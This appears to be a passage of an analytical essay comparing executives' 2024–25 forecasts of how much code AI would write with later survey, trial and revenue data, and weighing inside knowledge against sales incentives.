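METR ran a randomized trial from February to June 2025, the months around Amodei's forecast. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, according to METR (2026). Patel raised this study with Amodei.

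The projects help explain the result. One participant, who described the trial on domenic.me, was working on a project to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. Someone who has spent years on code like that may fix a bug faster than they can explain it to an AI tool.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI cut the time per task by about 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many developers had moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex since the first trial.

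METR considers the second result unreliable because by then many developers did not want to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that required them to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR thinks the true gain was probably larger. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have discouraged people from joining.

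METR has since relied partly on surveys. In one published in May (METR, 2026), respondents gave a median estimate that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that developers in the first trial had wrongly thought AI was speeding them up.

The first trial is now mainly evidence about mid-2025. It suggests that the tools available then were not ready to take over mature code from the people who knew it best, even if those people believed otherwise.

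### The industry's share at each deadline

The table gives rough ranges for AI's share of new professional code worldwide, estimated by judgment rather than calculated. AI's share means code that AI generated and people did not substantially rewrite.

| Date | Forecast due, if it covered the whole industry | Nearest evidence | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | DX: 22%; Sonar: 42%, including assisted code | 20–35% |
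| March 2026 | AI writes "essentially all" code (Amodei) | DX: 27% | 25–40% |
| June 2026 | Most developers are not coding (Garman) | JetBrains: 42–47%; DX: 52%; Jellyfish: 28% | 35–50% |

The estimates rely little on signed commits, which miss too much AI-written code. They are also somewhat lower than DX's latest figure, because companies that pay to measure their engineers are probably ahead of others in adopting AI. The true share of lines could be higher if heavy users of agents produce far more code than other programmers.

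Applied to all code across the industry, Amodei's prediction of 90% was about three times the actual share in September 2025. Krishna's prediction of 20–30% was close to right for that date. Amodei's forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code within twelve months also missed by a wide margin, even if the twelve months are counted from the deadline for his 90% prediction.

Garman's forecast came closer. JetBrains found that in mid-2026, more than half of developers wrote less than 20% of their code entirely by hand. But many of them still wrote code with AI's help, and only about a fifth of developers had handed more than 80% of their code to agents, so most were still coding in Garman's sense.

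As of December 2026, AI probably writes more than half of new code on average. Its share was already close to half in June, and Amplifying's count of pull requests marked by Claude Code rose by 19% in four weeks that autumn. But AI doesn't write most of the code everywhere. In the JetBrains survey, 23% of developers still wrote about three-quarters of their code by hand.

### Why the laboratories were ahead

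Google reported a 50% share in autumn 2025, and Greenblatt estimated about the same for Anthropic's merged code that October. The wider industry seems to have reached that level eight months to a year later. That delay is short for a change in how millions of people work, but longer than the three to six months in Amodei's prediction.

Nearly all developers used agents in 2026, so access explains little of the gap. Developers differed in how much of their code they had agents write. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32–35% had agents write more than 80% of it, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. China had the lowest share in Daniotti and colleagues' data for 2024, so a country can catch up quickly.

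The evidence is mixed on Amodei's explanation that large companies take many months longer than start-ups to adopt AI. DX found a median share of around 50% at companies of all sizes, though the large companies in its data may be unusually advanced because they already measure how their engineers work. But JetBrains' annual report found that small companies were much more likely to have adopted AI, according to DoNews' *JetBrains发布2026开发者报告* (2026).

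Old code is a bigger obstacle. In the Sonar survey, 62% of those who used AI to create new projects found it very effective, compared with 42% of those who used it to change existing code. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found agents in new projects at more than twice the rate an earlier study found in a broader sample. The consultancy BCG (2025) surveyed about 500 technology executives in November 2025 and found that fewer than 10% had deployed generative AI tools for old code.

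A bank may run software that is decades old, with few tests and no record of why someone wrote it that way. An AI agent can't easily tell which oddities are mistakes and which another system depends on. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so its engineers have much less such code. AI can still work on some old code, though, as Amazon's Java upgrades showed.

Security and legal checks also slow companies down, since using an outside vendor's agent can mean sending it private code. An AI lab that uses its own model can skip much of this review. It also doesn't pay a vendor's prices, which Jellyfish puts at $813 a month for the heaviest users.

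Sonar found that 38% of developers thought AI-written code took more effort to review than a colleague's code, while 27% thought it took less. DX reports that the median pull request also grew, from 44 lines to 72 in a year. Companies have mostly kept people involved in review. At Jellyfish's median customer, AI was the only reviewer for 0.7% of merged pull requests.

Anthropic ran into the same bottleneck in code review, so the bottleneck alone can't explain why the laboratories were ahead. But it gives other companies less reason to generate more code with AI, because they can't merge code that nobody has time to review.

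## What the executives knew and what they stood to gain

The executives may have made these forecasts because they knew things that outsiders didn't, or because they wanted to promote their products. Both could be true of the same person, but inside knowledge and salesmanship would probably lead to different mistakes.

Honest, well-informed forecasters should make fairly small errors, some too early and some too late. They should be more accurate about what they can observe directly, such as an unreleased model or their own engineers' habits, than about how quickly banks and hospitals will change. Forecasters motivated only by self-interest should consistently predict too much AI too soon, and their errors could be of any size. They should also make bolder predictions where being wrong has few consequences, such as on a podcast, than in front of investors who can sue.

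### The size and direction of the errors

The deadlines ranged from a few months to five years, so a seven-month delay matters more for some forecasts than for others. Dividing the time an event took by the time the speaker allowed makes the forecasts comparable. A forecast that came true at its deadline scores 1, and one that took twice as long scores 2. For Amodei's 90% forecast, which gave a range of three to six months, the table uses six.

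| Forecast and reading | Time allowed | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: 90% of code at Anthropic | 6 months | 14–18 months | 2.3–3 |
| Amodei: 90% of code everywhere | 6 months | Nearly 21 months so far | Above 3.4 |
| Weil: AI beats every human at programming contests | 9–10 months | About 16 months | About 1.7 |
| Zuckerberg: AI solves most of a mid-level engineer's coding problems | 12 months | About 12 months | About 1 |
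| Zuckerberg: AI does a mid-level engineer's whole job | 12 months | Probably not yet, after nearly 23 months | Above 1.9 |
| Garman: most Amazon developers write little code by hand | 24 months | 24 months or slightly more | About 1 |
| Scott: 95% of new code at a large technology company | 5 years | About 27 months, if Google's trend continues | About 0.5 |

Most of the errors were predictions that things would happen too early, as one would expect from self-interested speakers. But on the narrower readings the errors are modest, since nothing took more than about three times as long as the speaker allowed. If the executives had been saying whatever would sell, their claims would be unlikely to end up so close to what happened.

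The forecasts with the shortest deadlines were the least accurate. This is slight evidence that the executives were sincere, since a cynical speaker would have reason to save the boldest claims for a date so distant that nobody will check. The evidence is only slight because a forecast for this year gets more attention than one for 2030, and customers are deciding what to buy this year.

Amodei and Scott spoke three weeks apart, and both of their companies sold coding tools, yet Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within six months and Scott expected 95% within five years. Krishna, whose company also sells AI to businesses, expected only 20–30%. A shared interest in selling AI can't explain such different numbers. They may differ because each man generalized from the code he knew. Anthropic's code was at most four years old, while Microsoft and IBM maintain software that goes back decades.

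The table is short, and news coverage influenced which forecasts are in it. An executive who predicted in early 2025 that AI would write 40% of code within two years would have made no headlines. The famous forecasts therefore lean towards optimism, even if executives as a group did not.

### What Amodei could have known in March 2025

Amodei was projecting a trend. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic had been in the low single digits until two weeks before he spoke, but models had quickly become able to complete harder tasks. According to Anthropic, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes, and a year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 could do tasks that take about an hour and a half.

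Anthropic reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. At those rates, an hour and a half in March 2025 would grow to between three and a half and seven hours by late November. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which was released that month, was nearly five hours. A projection made that spring of the models' abilities would have been about right.

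Amodei went wrong when he used what a model can do to predict how much of a company's code it would write. Anthropic had almost no data on that share, because its engineers had barely begun to use agents. The evidence about ability was hardly secret, since Sonnet 3.7 was already on sale.

Staff at AI labs get new models before release. Anthropic's charts of its engineers' work list Claude Mythos Preview twice, first when staff got access and again at its release. This head start lasts weeks or months, so it could help with a six-month forecast but would help little with Scott's five-year one.

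Altman's forecast is the clearest case of inside knowledge, because it drew on an unreleased model that outsiders couldn't have known about. The model, which he mentioned in Tokyo, ranked about 50th among competitive programmers, while o3 had ranked 175th. If both rankings used the same scale, OpenAI had gained 125 places in about two months, and first place by December looked well within reach. Knowing this made Altman overconfident. Reaching first place took until July 2026, perhaps because the top few dozen people are much further apart in skill than those below them.

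### The view from inside a laboratory

People at an AI laboratory see AI coding under unusually good conditions. In the winter of 2025–26, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that Claude wrote "pretty much 100%" of "our code", as quoted in SemiAnalysis' *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*. He probably meant his own team's code. An Anthropic spokesperson gave 70–90% for the whole company in January, while developers at DX's customers put the share at 27% for the first quarter. Someone whose colleagues already use AI to write nearly all their code can easily conclude that it will soon write nearly all code everywhere.

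Cherny's team also builds the tool it uses. If Claude Code keeps mishandling a certain kind of file, the team can fix the tool, while an engineer at a bank can only report the problem and wait. Software companies call using their own products "dogfooding", and Redwood Research mentions it in discussing Anthropic's share of AI-written code. The practice improves the product first for the kind of work its makers do.

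A laboratory's own tests can also give a flattering picture. Anthropic's best model had a 64% success rate at suggesting next steps, measured at moments when researchers had taken a wrong turn. In a footnote, Anthropic describes a second set of 127 cases in which the researcher's next step was already good, and the models' suggestions were better in only about 20% of those. Anthropic published both results and explained the difference, but people repeat the 64% figure.

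Many of Anthropic's employees joined because of its safety mission, which makes most sense to people who already expect AI to become very powerful soon. A company full of such people would tend to predict fast progress even if it had nothing to sell, so forecasts of fast progress are poor evidence of dishonesty.

### The money in coding tools

Companies spent little on AI coding tools when the first forecasts appeared. The best-known estimates of the market come from the investment firm Menlo Ventures. According to SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?*, Menlo put spending on AI coding at $4 billion in 2025, seven times the 2024 total. That implies a little under $600 million in 2024, when Garman spoke. Rojas (2026) reported in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that Menlo's estimate for 2026 is $34 billion, including $24 billion for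 Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe that the market is huge and that Anthropic leads it. It discloses the investment in its 2025 report by marking Anthropic's name with an asterisk. Its 2026 estimate combines its own market analysis with a survey of nearly 400 people who manage AI spending at American companies. The exact figure may be off, but a market of tens of billions of dollars is consistent with Anthropic's accounts.

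Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, when Amodei made his forecast, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares, so the company wanted them to impress investors but risked lawsuits if they were false. They cover all of its products. In February 2026, a month after Amodei's forecast at Davos, Anthropic put the run-rate revenue of Claude Code alone (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at more than $2.5 billion, in an announcement publicizing a $30 billion funding round (quoted in Willison, 2026).

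Programmers are especially good customers. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that people at large companies who use Claude for work other than coding bring in less than $75 a month on average. Jellyfish puts the cost of the heaviest users of coding agents at $813. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since one is an average and the other an extreme, but they help explain why executives talked so much about code.

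The executives' interests also overlap. Nolan reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Garman's and Scott's employers therefore profit when customers choose Claude, even though both companies sell competing tools.

The wish to sell tools explains Zuckerberg's forecasts less well, because Meta had no coding agent for outside customers until August 2026. But he had other reasons to sound confident, since Meta was under pressure to justify its spending on AI and its leaders wanted staff to use it, as the company's targets for AI-written code show. A chief executive who announces that AI will soon write most of the company's code is partly telling employees to use it. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for the number of lines they write.

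AI companies also have to commit to buying computing power years in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. A company in this position badly needs investors to believe that AI will soon do far more work than it does now. But signing such contracts would be reckless for anyone who didn't believe that. Most of this spending comes well after the forecasts of early 2025, so it is better evidence about Amodei's later forecasts.

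Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI builds better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Claude's ability to write code is therefore both a product Anthropic sells and the way it hopes to build the next one. Amodei's March 2025 prediction could have been both sincere and a sales pitch.

### Marc Benioff's hiring freeze at Salesforce

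"We're not going to hire any new engineers this year," Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the business software company Salesforce, said on an earnings call in early 2025. He attributed the decision to a 30% rise in engineers' productivity. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers*, he added that the company would expand its sales staff "pretty dramatically". The products they would sell included Salesforce's own AI agents.

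By July, Benioff was calling Salesforce "customer zero" for these agents and saying that they did 30–50% of all the work at the company, Fortune (2025) reported. Salesforce's claim that it had stopped hiring because the agents worked so well was also a strong advertisement for them.

Benioff later told the technology show TBPN that he had kept Salesforce's engineering headcount "mostly flat" at about 15,000, according to ITPro. Keeping headcount flat still involves hiring to replace engineers who leave. If a tenth of them leave in a year, Salesforce has to recruit 1,500 to stay at 15,000. If Benioff meant from the start that he wouldn't increase the total, he kept his word.

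Benioff could have kept the hiring freeze whether or not the agents worked, because he decides how many engineers Salesforce employs. The freeze also required much less than the 30% productivity gain he claimed. Salesforce's revenue was growing by 9% a year. If its need for engineers grew at the same rate, it would normally have added about 1,350, and a 9% productivity gain would have made up for them. A 30% gain would have been equivalent to adding 4,500. The freeze is therefore consistent with Benioff's figure, but also with a gain a third as large.

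He has more basis for his claims about customer support. In August 2025 he said Salesforce had cut its support workforce from 9,000 to 5,000, according to Fortune (2026). Support agents answer many similar questions, often from existing documents, so their work is easier to automate than an engineer's.

Benioff pointed out in ITPro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers* that big technology companies were still hiring engineers, and he did not claim that AI could replace them. In spring 2026, Salesforce was planning to hire more graduates and interns.

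Benioff said he was hiring people in "customer success", who help clients use what they have bought, because building agents that worked well still took a good deal of learning and support. This may be the most informative part of his account. He had a strong incentive to make adoption sound easy, so his willingness to pay for these extra staff is better evidence than his productivity figure. It also fits the industry data showing that most companies had access to agents long before agents wrote most of their code.

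### Warnings and the price of a miss

Amodei has often described fast progress as a danger. In September 2026 he called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down", according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). A few months earlier, Anthropic had written that the world should be able to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, and that it expected to do so itself if its competitors verifiably did the same. Nolan noted that the company, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time.

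The fact that Amodei's prediction was too early doesn't show whether he was trying to warn people or sell them something, because he would have had a reason to predict early in either case. If the public needs time to prepare, a warning that comes a year too soon does less harm than one that comes a year too late.

The warnings may also be good for business, since a technology that needs slowing down sounds powerful. They matter to employees too. Anthropic told investors that staff might leave if they come to feel the company isn't living up to its values. But a general slowdown would limit what Anthropic could sell. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

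Fear of being wrong should make executives more careful, particularly those who want people to believe their warnings. Greenblatt's advice not to put much trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff statements shows how a missed prediction can damage credibility. But customers don't seem to have minded the missed deadline, since Anthropic's half-yearly revenue rose more than 13-fold over a period that included it. Companies can try a coding agent themselves, so they have little reason to care whether its maker's chief executive got a date wrong.

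Executives seem more careful when a mistake could do them more harm. Zuckerberg's forecast of an AI engineer, for example, was weaker on the investor call than on Rogan's podcast. Anthropic's share filing is more restrained than its leaders' speeches, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI there to sound like a normal company. At least some of the boldness in the forecasts came from executives speaking in settings where a bold claim carried little risk for them.

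There is also evidence that the speakers believed what they said. Meta made a costly plan to reorganize around agents, and Anthropic put an even bolder forecast than Amodei's in writing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the recommendations that Anthropic sent to the White House in March 2025, the month of Amodei's coding forecast. In them, the company said it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Anyone who expected that could fairly naturally also expect AI to write 90% of code by September 2025.

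### How outsiders' forecasts compare

Self-interest doesn't seem to have badly distorted the executives' judgment, since people with nothing to sell mostly made worse forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic, and only slightly.

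Todd took questions with numerical answers, many of them from a forecasting panel he had joined in August 2025, and compared the predictions with what happened. For his own forecasts, he also checked whether the result fell inside the range he had given. Three of the five did, and the other two forecasts had predicted much slower progress than occurred.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
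| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of contest programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average forecaster) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
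| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests assuming that whatever company leaders expect within six months will take six to 18 months, or a ratio between 1 and 3 on the scale used earlier. Weil's forecast falls well within that range. Amodei's falls just within it if he meant Anthropic's own code, but has already exceeded it if he meant everyone's.

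Todd has a stake in this verdict. He argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030, and critics accused him of falling for executives' hype. But other evidence supports what he says about the outsiders. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes the panel he joined, reports that the great majority of its members' forecasts fell far short of what laboratory leaders were saying. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel's experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, moving closer to the leaders' view.

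The scoring date also matters, because forecasts of fast progress come due first. *2025 in AI predictions* marked as false one commentator's prediction that an OpenAI model would probably solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of mathematics' most famous open questions, during 2025. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for this kind of breakthrough was about 2054. If the 2026 solution holds up, the commentator's prediction was about nine months too early and the researchers' median was nearly three decades too late, but anyone scoring forecasts at the end of 2025 would have counted only the first mistake. Verdicts from that time on Amodei's and Weil's predictions have the same bias.

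Todd's account of his own errors also suggests what the insiders may have known. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 outsiders couldn't tell whether that would last. Todd often settled on a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. People at the laboratories could see early results from the next models and knew how much computing power they had to train the ones after that, so they had better reason to expect the faster trend to continue. Even they may have underestimated the pace. Amodei said in a September interview that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress, according to the title CBS News gave a clip from it.

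A reader who replied to Todd's 2025 article on the forum page *The case for AGI by 2030* thought company leaders' statements were weak evidence because of their incentives. The reader noted that Amodei had told Patel 20 months earlier that something much like AGI was two to three years away. In March 2025, Amodei was saying two to four years. If he had the same level of AI in mind, his predicted date had moved back by about as much time as had passed, as one would expect from a salesman. The forecasts about code are better evidence on this point because they had firm deadlines and most of what they predicted happened within about a year of them, at least at the speakers' own companies.

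Todd's conclusion applies better to forecasts of what AI can do than to forecasts of how much it will be used. Most of his questions concern what AI can do, as did Weil's forecast and, to a large extent, Zuckerberg's in January 2025. Amodei and Garman forecast how much AI would be used. The closest question to theirs in the table is about the share of work done with AI's help. Outsiders predicted 4% and the result was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than on LiveCodeBench Pro. Krishna's forecast of 20–30% was also far closer than Amodei's 90% to the share of code AI was writing across the industry in September 2025. Knowing how good the next model would be helped the executives predict what AI could do, but did little to help them predict how soon employers such as banks would let their programmers use it.
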